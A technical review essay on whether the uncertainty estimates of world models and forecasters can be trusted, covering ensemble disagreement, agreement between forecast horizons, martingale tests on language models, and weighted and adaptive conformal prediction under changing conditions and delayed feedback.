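Berger and colleagues think that the model has an attractor, meaning that it pulls its rollouts towards situations that were common in training. They reduced the latent states to two dimensions and drew arrows for the model's typical movements. A rollout that began in an unfamiliar state soon joined the main flow of familiar ones. They made the same plot for a probabilistic ensemble that worked on physical measurements of a similar running robot. There, a rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, and the ensemble's members disagreed strongly. They describe the plots as observations, not definitive evidence. The two models also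 had slightly different tasks, so the use of latent states may not fully explain the difference.

Ensemble disagreement can miss a large error when the model's predictions move towards an attractor in a region with plenty of training data. Suppose a balloon hangs motionless 30 metres from its launch pad, where no training flight went, and the model wrongly predicts that it will halve its distance from the pad at every step. After five steps, the model places the balloon 0.9 metres from the pad. The ensemble members agree about what happens next because they have plenty of training data there. Their predictions are right for a balloon at 0.9 metres, so their agreement gives no warning that the real balloon is still 30 metres away.

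The way Berger and colleagues measured disagreement may also contribute. Their five networks all predicted from the same imagined state, much as RWM-U's heads did, so the disagreement at each point covered only one step. They did not try rolling the networks out separately, which would widen the spread if the networks drifted in different directions. If all of them were pulled towards the same familiar region, however, they would probably end up agreeing again.

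The attractor would also explain the inflated rewards in imagined rollouts, because a trained agent's familiar states tend to be those where it does well. If a running robot stumbles in a way the model has rarely seen, the imagined rollout may drift back to smooth running while the real robot falls over. A penalty based on disagreement at each step would not remove the extra reward, because disagreement is low once the imagined robot is running again.

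Berger and colleagues did not measure how much this harmed the policies, but it did not prevent their agents from learning all four tasks from imagined rollouts. The agents were rewarded for good behaviour continuously, and the bias could be different where a robot receives a reward only at the end.

### What survives of the first view

The evidence is against using the disagreement at a single step as an error bar for the whole forecast up to that step. It does not refute the basic argument for rollouts, which assumes a complete state and correct one-step probabilities.

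The case for penalising uncertain steps holds up better, because MOPO's guarantee requires only that the penalty be at least as large as the new error at each step. In the balloon example, the model's first step from 30 metres to 15 is wrong by 15 metres, so a valid penalty would reduce the reward there even though every later step looked safe. A rollout can't drift from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one without some wrong steps. But Singh's results show that disagreement in practice can be much smaller than the one-step error, so the proof doesn't cover using disagreement as the penalty unless it is corrected.

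For RWM-U, rolling out the ensemble members separately is the best-supported fix. Training separate networks appears to help further, but also replacing the faulty variance loss brought no additional gain. Rescaling the uncertainty is still necessary for anyone who needs stated probabilities, and it requires outcomes from the conditions in which the robot will work.

The proposed fixes for latent models are mostly untested. Wan and colleagues designed a loss to make variance grow with the horizon, which might stop the uncertainty estimate from falling, but the results they report are about control. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how these models learn their latent states, and that a better uncertainty estimate alone can't solve it. They suggest restructuring the latent space but have not tried it. New images limited the errors in their experiments, but a robot can't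 get new images for steps it has only imagined.

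## Does agreement between horizons show that a forecast is right?

Rescaling a model's uncertainty requires recorded outcomes, which are scarce at long horizons. A robot could compare the model's forecasts with each other in the middle of a task, because that doesn't require any outcomes. In the real world, moving forward two seconds is the same as moving forward one second twice. So if the model's two-second forecast differs from the result of chaining two one-second forecasts, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong.

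Agreement between horizons is only weak evidence that a forecast is right, because many wrong models also agree with themselves. It shows that the forecasts fit some possible world, which may not be the real one. For example, a model might assume that a steady wind carries a balloon 0.3 metres per step when there is actually no wind. Its 64-step forecast is wrong by 19.2 metres, and two 32-step forecasts in a row give the same wrong answer. A model that always predicts no change also agrees with itself at every horizon.

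Even disagreement proves an error only under certain conditions. As in the example of the balloon in an unknown wind, correct forecasts can fail to compose when the state leaves something out. Correct forecasts of averages can also fail to compose. Suppose a ball on a ridge rolls one metre to the left or right with equal probability, and then either stays against a wall on the left or rolls on to the five-metre mark on the right. Its average position is 0 after the first stage and 2 metres after the second. A model that chains average positions would start the second stage from 0, back on the ridge, and forecast 0 again. The chained and direct forecasts differ by 2 metres, although the model gives the correct average from every starting point. Disagreement is therefore the clearest evidence of an error when the state is complete and the system has no randomness. Otherwise, the test has to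 compare whole distributions.

### One long jump against two short ones

Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, use this comparison as an error alarm for physical simulations. They train a network f that takes a state s and a number of steps T, and outputs the state T steps later in one pass. It learns from the results of conventional simulators at horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, so it has also practised half of every horizon it is tested on. The alarm measures the distance between one long jump and two jumps of half the length:

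disagreement = ‖f(s, T) − f(f(s, T/2), T/2)‖.

They prove that an accurate model can't disagree with itself by much. Suppose every jump in the test is off by at most ε, and the real system stretches a difference between two states by at most a factor of L over T/2 steps. The long jump adds an error of at most ε. The first half-jump also adds at most ε, which the real dynamics can stretch to Lε during the second half, and the second half-jump adds another ε. Together,

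disagreement ≤ ε(2 + L).

If L is 1 and the two answers are 9 centimetres apart, at least one of the three jumps must be off by 3 centimetres or more. The test can't show which one, so the long forecast may be right and a half-jump wrong.

The bound assumes that the real dynamics are smooth enough for L to be finite, and that the predicted midpoint stays where the model is accurate. It does not hold at a shock wave or a collision, where a tiny change in the starting state can produce a very different result. Networks tend to make their largest errors there, so an alarm should go off, but the proof does not guarantee it. The proof also sets no limit on the error when the disagreement is small.

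### Results on three physical systems

Lakshmanan and Chopra tested the alarm on a chemical reaction whose fronts spread across a surface, a gas with shock waves, and a ball bouncing inside a cube. They tested each system at six horizons, from 2 to 64 steps, and on three sets of cases, which made 54 combinations. One set came from familiar conditions, one from slightly outside the training range, and one from far outside it.

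In each combination, they counted the quarter of cases with the largest errors as failures. They then measured how well disagreement identified these failures using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen non-failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The AUROC was above 0.5 in 53 of the 54 combinations, with a median of 0.76, so a failure typically showed more disagreement than a non-failure about three times in four.

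These figures come from one trained network per system. The researchers also retrained each network three times from different random starting weights, and the averages for the gas were considerably lower.

| System | AUROC range, one network | AUROC range, average of three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction | 0.64–0.77 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Gas with shock waves | 0.82–1.00 | 0.70–0.87 |
| Bouncing ball | 0.44–0.96 | 0.43–0.92 |

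Only one result was below chance, 0.44 for the ball far outside its training conditions at 16 steps. With three networks, the average at 16 steps was 0.59, and the result below chance was instead 0.43 at 32 steps. Lakshmanan and Chopra attribute the errors there to miscounted bounces, which no longer depended on the length of the jump.

Missing information may also contribute. Gravity and the bounciness of the walls varied between trajectories, but the network received only the ball's position, velocity and spin. If the walls are much bouncier than in training, the long jump and the half-jumps can all predict rebounds typical of ordinary walls, and the test can't detect this shared error.

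The comparison with ensembles also depends on which networks are included. Under familiar conditions at 16, 32 and 64 steps, the two-jump test had an average AUROC of 0.82, against 0.77 for the disagreement among three separately trained networks. If the averages from the three retrained networks replace the original figures, the two-jump test also scores 0.77. The two methods are probably equally good at ranking errors, but the two-jump test has the practical advantage of needing only one trained network.

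The ranking is good enough to be useful. When a program sent the conventional simulator the quarter of cases with the largest disagreement, the average error at 64 steps under familiar conditions fell by between 43% and 52%. Sending a random quarter would have reduced it by 25%, since the simulator's answers count as exact. Selecting by disagreement beat random selection in all 54 combinations, although the gain was sometimes under ten percentage points for the ball outside its training conditions.

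AUROC and rank correlation depend only on order, so these results don't show how large an error to expect from a given disagreement. Lakshmanan and Chopra suggest using conformal prediction for this but leave it to future work.

### What happens when agreement becomes the goal

Training a model only to reduce disagreement between horizons can make its forecasts agree without making them more accurate. Lakshmanan and Chopra used the two-jump disagreement as the only training loss for the chemical reaction and the gas. Over 20 passes through the data, the loss fell roughly a millionfold, while the error measured against the simulator stayed flat. The networks had learned to return their input unchanged, and these forecasts of no change agreed almost perfectly.

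The loss comes from a method for speeding up diffusion models. This collapse can't occur there because returning the noisy input unchanged does not satisfy the loss, but a model of physical motion can collapse this way. Farebrother and colleagues guard against the collapse in their jumpy world models by including a recorded step in every training target.

Learning from real outcomes at several horizons worked much better. Lakshmanan and Chopra compared networks trained only on 64-step outcomes with networks trained on all the horizons. At 64 steps, the mean squared error of the first group was 1.7 times as large for the gas and 6 times as large for the ball. Training on the shorter horizons too therefore improved forecasts at the longest one, without any loss that rewarded agreement.

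Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, studied a consistency loss that real data anchor in this way. Their model encodes a video frame as a latent state and rolls it forward. The loss compares the rollout with the encoded real frames 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps later:

loss = reconstruction error + one-step error + λ × (sum of squared differences at the six horizons).

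The weight λ sets how much the longer horizons count. Despite its name, the "consistency" term penalises a rollout for differing from the recorded future, so a rollout in which nothing moves would score badly on a video of moving objects.

Besides the error, they measured how far the learned dynamics push states apart. They took pairs of latent states, rolled each state forward 20 steps, and divided the final distance between them by the initial distance. The reported expansion is the 95th percentile of these ratios, so a value below 1 means at least 95% of the pairs moved closer together.

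On Moving-MNIST, a set of synthetic videos of moving handwritten digits, raising λ from 0 to 0.8 reduced the expansion from 4.96 to 1.01 and the 20-step error from 0.365 to 0.177, averaged over six training runs. A λ of 0.2 gave nearly all of this improvement, with an expansion of 1.04 and the same error, so including the longer horizons in the loss mattered far more than their exact weight.

The contraction did not carry over to three other tasks, where no training run brought the expansion below 1. At a λ of 0.8, the expansion fell from 2.51 to 1.74 for a simulated pendulum and rose from 2.96 to 3.17 for a pole balanced on a cart. For real videos of people walking, running and gesturing, it fell from 3.32 to 1.54 at a λ of 1.2. The prediction error for the cart and pole still fell, so forecasts can improve without contraction.

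Bhand and Joshi suspected that the digits were easier because no actions disturb them. When they added random noise to the digit model's transitions during training, the expansion rose roughly linearly with the amount of noise. Their explanation fits the two control tasks but not the human videos, which have no actions and still showed expansion above 1.

Contraction is also a doubtful goal for a forecaster. A model that sent every state to the same point would have an expansion of zero and would be useless. An upright pole magnifies small differences, so an accurate model must magnify them too. In the pendulum task, a simple planner scored −713 on average with a λ of 0, −756 with 0.8 and −768 with 1.2, where higher is better. With three training runs per setting, these differences may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that contraction helped.

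Bhand and Joshi measured prediction error and geometry. Their model forecasts a single future without error bars. A lower error would allow narrower error bars, but it doesn't show that a model's own error bars have the right width.

### Language models that change their minds without evidence

Language models offer another way to test agreement, because they assign a probability to every possible next word and their output can be added to the prompt. Data that a model generates itself adds no new information about the world. By the martingale property, adding such data to the prompt may change the model's forecast in a single run, but the average forecast over many runs should stay the same.

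Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain the test with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model can forecast the outcome for one of the remaining patients directly, or it can first invent results for the other missing patients, one after another, and then forecast that patient's outcome. Suppose the direct forecast is a 60% chance of recovery, but the average forecast over many sets of invented results is 66%. The extra 6 points came from results the model invented. The order of the patients carries no information in a trial like this, so a coherent forecaster would give 60% both ways.

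Falck and colleagues ran such tests on simple synthetic data with models that included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The forecasts passed when the invented sequences were short, but drifted in some of the tests with longer ones. They concluded that these models did not learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian reasoner would. The models are now old, so the test is more useful today than these results.

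Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, with its earlier answers in context. At each line, they read the probability of every option directly from the network. Averaged over many runs, these probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

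Kim and colleagues tested two ways to remove the early drift. In "answer seeding", they asked the question separately one or five times in the usual way and put those answers into the prompt before the repeated answering began. They also fine-tuned the model to move its forecast for an early answer towards its own average forecast for a later one, which they held fixed during training. Both methods reduced the drift, and combining them worked best.

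They then compared the settled probabilities with the correct answers. The table gives the accuracy on three sets of questions, with the expected calibration error in percentage points in brackets.

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 61.2% (24.6) | 80.5% (12.5) | 78.0% (10.7) |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% (17.6) | 62.6% (16.2) | 50.0% (12.7) |
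| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% (12.8) | 80.7% (12.6) | 78.0% (19.7) |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 62.3% (12.3) | 81.5% (19.4) | 78.0% (11.4) |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2% (15.7) | 80.5% (8.5) | 77.0% (6.7) |

With five seeds, the fine-tuned model was better calibrated than the original on all three sets, with almost the same accuracy. With one seed, it was worse calibrated than the original on two of the three. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the martingale property "does not monotonically improve calibration".

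Stable probabilities are not evidence that a model's answers are right. In the row without seeds, the probabilities were stable after enough repeated answers, but accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 50%, compared with 78% when the model answered once.

The gains in the last row may not come from coherence alone. The seeded methods average the probabilities over different sets of seed answers, and averaging tends to reduce overconfidence. To separate the two effects, one could average the original model's answers over differently worded prompts and compare the calibration.

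### When a revision can be predicted

Beliefs can also drift while a model reasons about a question. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had another language model rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the text supported an answer at each step of the reasoning. They then fitted a straight line that predicts each change in belief from the belief before it:

change in belief = M × (belief before) + constant.

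For a forecaster with the martingale property, the slope M is zero on average. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so the reasoning entrenches the starting opinion. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step. For questions about future events, it averaged 0.037, which means that the gap between a belief of 90% and a belief of 10% widened by about 3 percentage points on average at each step.

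Noise in the reported beliefs can also make revisions predictable. If an agent's real belief stays at 50% but its reports vary between 40% and 60%, a report of 60% will usually be followed by a lower one. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the martingale test to agents working on biochemical problems, uses an earlier belief to correct for this noise. Independent noise makes the slope more negative, so it can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

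Forecasts with larger violations tended to be less accurate. In the event forecasts with step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. A slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score worse than 0.25. He and colleagues could not show the same link for predictions of which research papers a conference would accept. They suspect that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers.

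### Can inconsistency identify poor forecasters?

Different questions can also expose a contradiction. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked language models groups of related questions about future events and applied ten rules of probability to the answers. They score a violation by treating the probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculating the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happened. For an event with stated probability p whose opposite has stated probability q, the guaranteed profit is

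−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. For 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failing a check. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed this check on more than half of the question pairs.

They then asked whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score, on questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency predicted inaccuracy perfectly.

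| Check | Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check is the closest to composing forecasts across horizons. For example, the chance that a tower stands at step 20, multiplied by the chance that it still stands at step 30 if it stood at step 20, must equal the chance that it stands at both. The expected-evidence check resembles the martingale property, with B or not B as the new information. It was a poor guide here, and the result is also unstable. When inconsistency was measured the researchers' other way, the check's correlation was 0.77 on market questions but only 0.06 on news questions.

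One possible reason for the difference is that a check gives more information about accuracy when uninformative answers can't pass it. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes the negation and expected-evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, because if one event has a 50% chance and a second has a 50% chance given the first, the chance of both is 25%, not 50%.

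Some of the correlation arises because stronger models do better in general. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions, so the conditional check seems to add information beyond general ability. But the study compared only a few forecasters, and it excluded those that did worse than always answering 50%. The correlations were also calculated across forecasters, so a violation on one question doesn't show how wrong that answer is.

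Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate in a test by Paleka and colleagues. Their system asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaces its answers with consistent probabilities. This reduced violations of the consistency checks that the system targeted, but did not reliably reduce violations of other checks.

### What agreement can be used for

Checking agreement between horizons works best as a way to detect possible errors. When a forecast fails the two-jump test, a system can send the case to a slower simulator, or a robot can look again. The conditional check can flag a weak forecaster years before its questions resolve. Measuring how many errors these checks miss still requires recorded outcomes.

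Agreement can also extend a check from short forecasts to long ones. Suppose recordings show that the half-jumps are off by at most ε, including those that start from predicted midpoints. Two half-jumps in a row are then off by at most ε(1 + L), so

error of the long jump ≤ disagreement + ε(1 + L).

If ε is 1 centimetre, L is 1 and the disagreement is 2 centimetres, the long forecast is off by at most 4 centimetres. The evidence about the world comes from the short forecasts, and agreement only extends it to the longer horizon. Without a valid ε, even perfect agreement doesn't limit the error, so agreement alone can't show that a forecast is right. The bound also requires a complete state and a system without randomness. Probabilistic forecasts can agree perfectly even when their error bars are half the correct size, as in the overconfident drone model.

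A model trained to make its forecasts agree must also be trained on real outcomes, and it matters which forecast is changed to match the other. In the balloon example with an unknown wind, the direct forecast trained on recorded flights has the correct spread, while the chained one-step forecasts are much too narrow. Training the direct forecast to match the chain would remove the disagreement but make the direct forecast too narrow as well. It is better to add what the flight so far has revealed about the wind to the model's state, so that accurate forecasts can agree.

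## Does calibration survive a change of conditions?

Recorded outcomes can calibrate a model only for the conditions they were recorded in, and those conditions can change in two ways. A robot may meet different situations or take different actions while the physics stays the same, in which case the old recordings still contain the errors the model makes now, but in the wrong proportions. The physics may also change, for example when the rubber pads on a gripper wear smooth, and then the old recordings don't contain those errors.

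Suppose a robot arm pushes boxes across a table, and a world model predicts where each box will stop. Its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre for gentle pushes and 3 centimetres for hard ones. In the recordings, 80% of the pushes are gentle, and an interval of ±2.37 centimetres contains 90% of the outcomes. A planner then starts using the model's forecasts to choose pushes, and it chooses hard ones 80% of the time because they finish the job sooner. The same interval now contains only 65% of the outcomes, because the planner has changed the mix of pushes, even though the boxes, the table and the model are the same.

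### An early test on images

Ordinary recalibration was already known to fail under changed conditions in image recognition. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on clean images and tested them on 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. One method they compared, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out images. Networks adjusted this way were well calibrated on clean images, but their calibration error rose significantly as the distortion grew.

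Ensembles of ten networks also got worse, but they held up best under strong distortion. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the ensembles' larger total size doesn't explain the result.

These classifiers label one image at a time, and their labels don't affect which image comes next. For a world model, the question is whether its error bars stay calibrated when the robot's actions change.

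### Reweighting past errors

If only the mix of cases has changed, an engineer can correct the mix. Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each past error a weight equal to how much more often such a case occurs now than in the recordings. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, work out this weight for a world model whose robot has switched to a new policy:

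w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)].

The first ratio compares how often the two policies visit state s, and the second compares how often they choose action a there. If the boxes start in the same places under both policies, the first ratio is 1. A hard push then gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a gentle push gets 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

Ordinary conformal prediction counts every past error equally. The weighted version gives each error a share of the total weight. The new case also gets a share, which counts as an infinitely large error because its outcome is still unknown. The method adds up the shares, starting with the smallest error, and extends the interval to the error at which the total reaches 90%. With plenty of recordings, this widens the interval for the boxes to ±4.6 centimetres, which contains 90% of the outcomes of the planner's pushes.

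With few recordings, the interval can become infinite. If there are only 20 recorded pushes, four of them hard, their weights add up to 20. A new hard push has a weight of 4, which is 17% of the new total of 24. The recorded errors make up only the other 83%, so they can never reach 90%. The infinite interval is useless as a forecast, but it is correct, because four hard pushes are too few to support a 90% interval.

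The weights are valid only if the same state and action lead to the same distribution of outcomes under both policies. This can fail even when the physics is unchanged. Suppose human operators recorded the data and pushed hard only when they knew a box was heavy, but the camera can't show how heavy a box is. The planner also pushes light boxes hard, and they slide much further than the boxes that were pushed hard in the recordings.

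The old policy must also have taken, at least occasionally, every action that the new one takes. A planner that always picks the best action from a continuous range fails this condition, because the recordings almost never contain that exact action. The engineer would have to compare something broader, such as the strength of the push, and assume that nothing else about the action affects the error.

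In practice the ratios are unknown, but a classifier can estimate them by learning to tell old cases from new ones using their states and actions. If it trains on equal numbers of both and gives a hard push an 80% chance of being new, the weight is 0.8/0.2, again 4. Training the classifier requires no outcomes from the new policy, so the correction can be ready before any arrive.

Errors in the estimated weights reduce the guaranteed coverage by a known amount:

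coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂).

Here α is the allowed miss rate, Q is the true distribution of new cases, and Q̂ is the distribution that the estimated weights imply. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between an event's probability under Q and its probability under Q̂. If 80% of the planner's pushes are hard but the weights imply 75%, the distance is 5 percentage points, and a nominal 90% interval still has at least 85% coverage.

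### A test on a real robot's recordings

Mittal and Gupta tested the method on a published world model that predicts a numerical summary of the next camera image. They used 192 recorded transitions from 15 episodes in which a real Franka robot arm picked up, pushed and folded things. The model's errors tended to increase with the size of the movement, with a rank correlation of 0.82. To create a shift, they drew calibration cases mostly from the small movements and test cases mostly from the large ones. They repeated this 50 times with 500 calibration cases each. The table gives the average coverage of nominal 90% sets.

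| Distance between calibration and test cases (TV) | Ordinary coverage | Coverage with learned weights | Coverage with weights capped at 5 | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², roughly the number of equally weighted errors that would carry as much information. It falls because a few errors carry most of the weight. Under the strongest shift, the correct weights ranged from 0.05 to 20. Capping them at 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, but it changed the distribution the weights represented, and coverage fell by 7 points.

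The experiment clearly shows that a change in actions alone can ruin calibration, since the model and the recorded outcomes were the same throughout. It is weaker evidence that the remedy would work for a real planner. Mittal and Gupta didn't run a planner but created the shift by resampling along one measured feature, and their classifier had exactly the right mathematical form for that shift. A real planner's choices could depend on everything in the image. The calibration and test cases also came from the same 192 transitions, so the test evaluates the weights but not whether the errors carry over to new recordings, and all the forecasts were for one step.

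### Where the weights stop working

The outcome of a forecast 100 steps ahead depends on all 100 actions, so its weight is a product of 100 ratios. Mittal and Gupta warn that such products can deteriorate with the horizon. In the box example, the weights for single pushes are 4 and 0.25, which reduce 500 recordings to an effective sample of 154. For sequences of five pushes, the weights range from about 0.001 to 1,024, which reduces 500 recorded sequences to an effective sample of about 1.4.

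Milder shifts cause the same problem at longer horizons. If the recordings contain 50% hard pushes and the planner makes 60%, each ratio is 1.2 or 0.8. Multiplying these ratios over 100 pushes reduces 500 recorded sequences to an effective sample of about 10. Some methods avoid this multiplication by directly estimating how often a policy visits each state. They help with a one-step forecast made late in a task, but not with a forecast that spans 100 chosen actions.

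Reweighting the recorded errors can't correct the intervals when the dynamics change. Suppose somebody polishes the table and all the model's errors double. The states and actions look the same as before, so the classifier detects no difference and the weights don't change. The corrected interval of ±4.6 centimetres then contains only 64% of the outcomes, about the same share as the uncorrected interval did when the planner took over. The recordings don't contain the errors needed to set the right width, so the robot has to make new pushes to measure them.

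### Adjusting the error level as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple way to learn from new outcomes. A program keeps a working error level α_t and uses it in place of the target α when it chooses an interval from recent errors. A working level of 0.05, for example, gives an interval wide enough for 95% of them. After each outcome, the program updates the level:

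α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss).

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level stops drifting only when a tenth of the outcomes are misses.

The method comes with a guarantee that assumes nothing about the world. If the level falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss. If it rises above one, the interval is empty and can't hit. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the misses must nearly balance the hits:

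|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

where α₁ is the starting level and T is the number of outcomes. Starting from 0.1, the right-hand side is 91/T, which is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 0.9 after 10,000. The bound holds when the dynamics change, and even when a planner changes its behaviour in response to the intervals.

The guarantee does not restrict when the misses happen. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 paper, calls it a weaker guarantee because it covers only the average over the data stream. A program that gave an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would satisfy it. More realistically, a robot that makes 1,000 forecasts may have all its 100 permitted misses just after the floor gets wet, when reliable forecasts matter most.

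Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, measuring coverage over windows of two trading years. With adaptation, coverage stayed about as close to 90% as would be expected by chance. With a fixed level, it was sometimes far from 90%, as with the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. However, a two-year window with 90% coverage still includes about 50 misses, which could all fall within a single quarter.

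A large step size γ makes the intervals adapt quickly to a change, but it also makes them swing between too wide and too narrow when nothing has changed. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005.

### Moving the interval instead of widening it

Adaptation of this kind changes only the width of the intervals. If a change makes every forecast too low by about the same amount, widening the intervals restores coverage but makes them wider than necessary. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lade, J. and Kumar, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated series jumps by 5 units and a linear model that isn't retrained is then off by 4 on average. The standard method reached 90% coverage with intervals 8.67 units wide. If the bias had been known, shifting the intervals to correct for it would have allowed a width of 3.43.

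Their version keeps a running average of recent signed errors at each horizon and shifts the interval by that average when it is large compared with the usual scatter. In the example, this cut the interval width to 5.50 with the same coverage.

The tests covered forecasts 1, 5, 12 and 24 steps ahead. The main measure was the interval score, where lower is better. For a 90% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The method reduced this score by an average of 16.7% when the level and noise of a simulated series changed together, and by 13.1% when only the level changed. In the first case, all of the improvement came from the linear model, whose score fell by 32%. The other model did not improve because it used the latest value as its forecast, which already corrected its bias.

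On three real datasets, the correction made the score 6% to 15% worse, though with eight runs per dataset the differences were not statistically significant. These datasets also contained no clear jump to correct, and Lade and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown a benefit on real data with a known shift. The bias is harder to estimate further ahead. On the weather data, the estimate fluctuated about eight times as much at 12 steps as at one, so the method can correct for noise at the horizons where an undetected bias would be largest.

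### Late scores at long horizons

Adapting to new conditions requires observed outcomes, and the outcome of a 100-step forecast is only known 100 steps later. Changed dynamics also harm long forecasts the most, because their effect builds up with each step.

Suppose a model of the balloon is perfectly calibrated for gusts when there is no steady wind, and then a steady wind of 0.3 metres per step begins. By step 100 the steady wind has carried the balloon 30 metres, but the model's 90% interval extends only 16 metres either side of its prediction.

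El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, work out what the delay does to the guarantee. For a forecast τ steps ahead, the update becomes

α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t).

With τ = 100, the level at step 201 depends on the level at step 101, which depends on the level at step 1, and the levels in between play no part. The method is therefore equivalent to 100 separate sequences, each of which updates once every 100 steps. The bound on the long-run miss rate grows in proportion to τ, from 91/T to 91τ/T. The table combines this with the balloon. Its last column assumes 50 steps per second, the rate of the four-legged robot's recordings.

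| Steps ahead | Coverage of the 90% interval once the wind blows | Outcomes needed to guarantee a miss rate within 1 point of the target | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 9,100 | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 75% | 91,000 | 30 minutes |
| 30 | 50% | 273,000 | 1.5 hours |
| 100 | 9% | 910,000 | 5 hours |

The coverage figures are for a model without adaptation. The guarantee describes the worst case. Recovery is usually much faster, but there is a limit on how fast the working level can move. Even if every forecast misses, lowering the level from 0.1 to zero takes 12 updates, or 12 steps for one-step forecasts and 1,200 steps for 100-step forecasts. Forecasts already under way when the wind starts give some earlier warning, because their last steps fall after the change. Adding new errors to the list of recent ones also widens the intervals, but the new 100-step errors arrive just as late.

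If a planner replans after every action, the robot never carries out a full 100-step plan, so there is no outcome to check that plan's forecast against. An engineer can instead run the model from an earlier state with the actions the robot actually took, then compare the forecast with what happened. This measures errors on the path the robot followed but leaves the forecasts for rejected plans unchecked.

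El Halabi and Brandt also simulated sudden changes with delays of up to 40 steps. Coverage generally fell further after a change when the delay was longer, but recovery time did not rise steadily. After the largest jump they tried, recovery took 131 steps with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. One reason may be that they chose the best γ for each delay after seeing the results, which a robot can't do, and larger values worked best at the longest delays. They also simulated the errors directly and gave them the same size at every delay, so their tests don't reflect the greater harm a change does to predictions further ahead.

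### What can be done about the delay

The most direct extension, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (2024), gives each horizon its own working level. Short horizons can then adapt quickly without waiting for the long ones, which still adapt late. The long-run guarantee holds at every horizon.

Whether late feedback is worth using depends on how long conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which errors stay correlated. In simulations where each error resembled the one before, large steps worked best when this ratio was well below one, because old misses were still relevant to the next forecast. Once the ratio passed one, small steps were generally better, since reacting to outdated misses only added noise.

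The same ratio matters for error bars scaled to current conditions. When the volatility of the errors changed over time, scaling the interval to the current volatility generally helped if the delay was shorter than the volatility's memory. In the most persistent case, it hurt once the delay was as long as that memory. Scaling to the volatility at the target moment helped throughout, but a robot would have to forecast that volatility as well as the original quantity.

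In *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, Wang and Hyndman (2024) use the relationship between errors at different horizons to try to predict a forecast's error before the outcome is known. Their method, AcMCP, combines past errors at the same horizon with predicted errors at the shorter horizons of the same forecast, and moves the interval accordingly. Its long-run coverage is at least the target at every horizon, even if the error predictions are poor.

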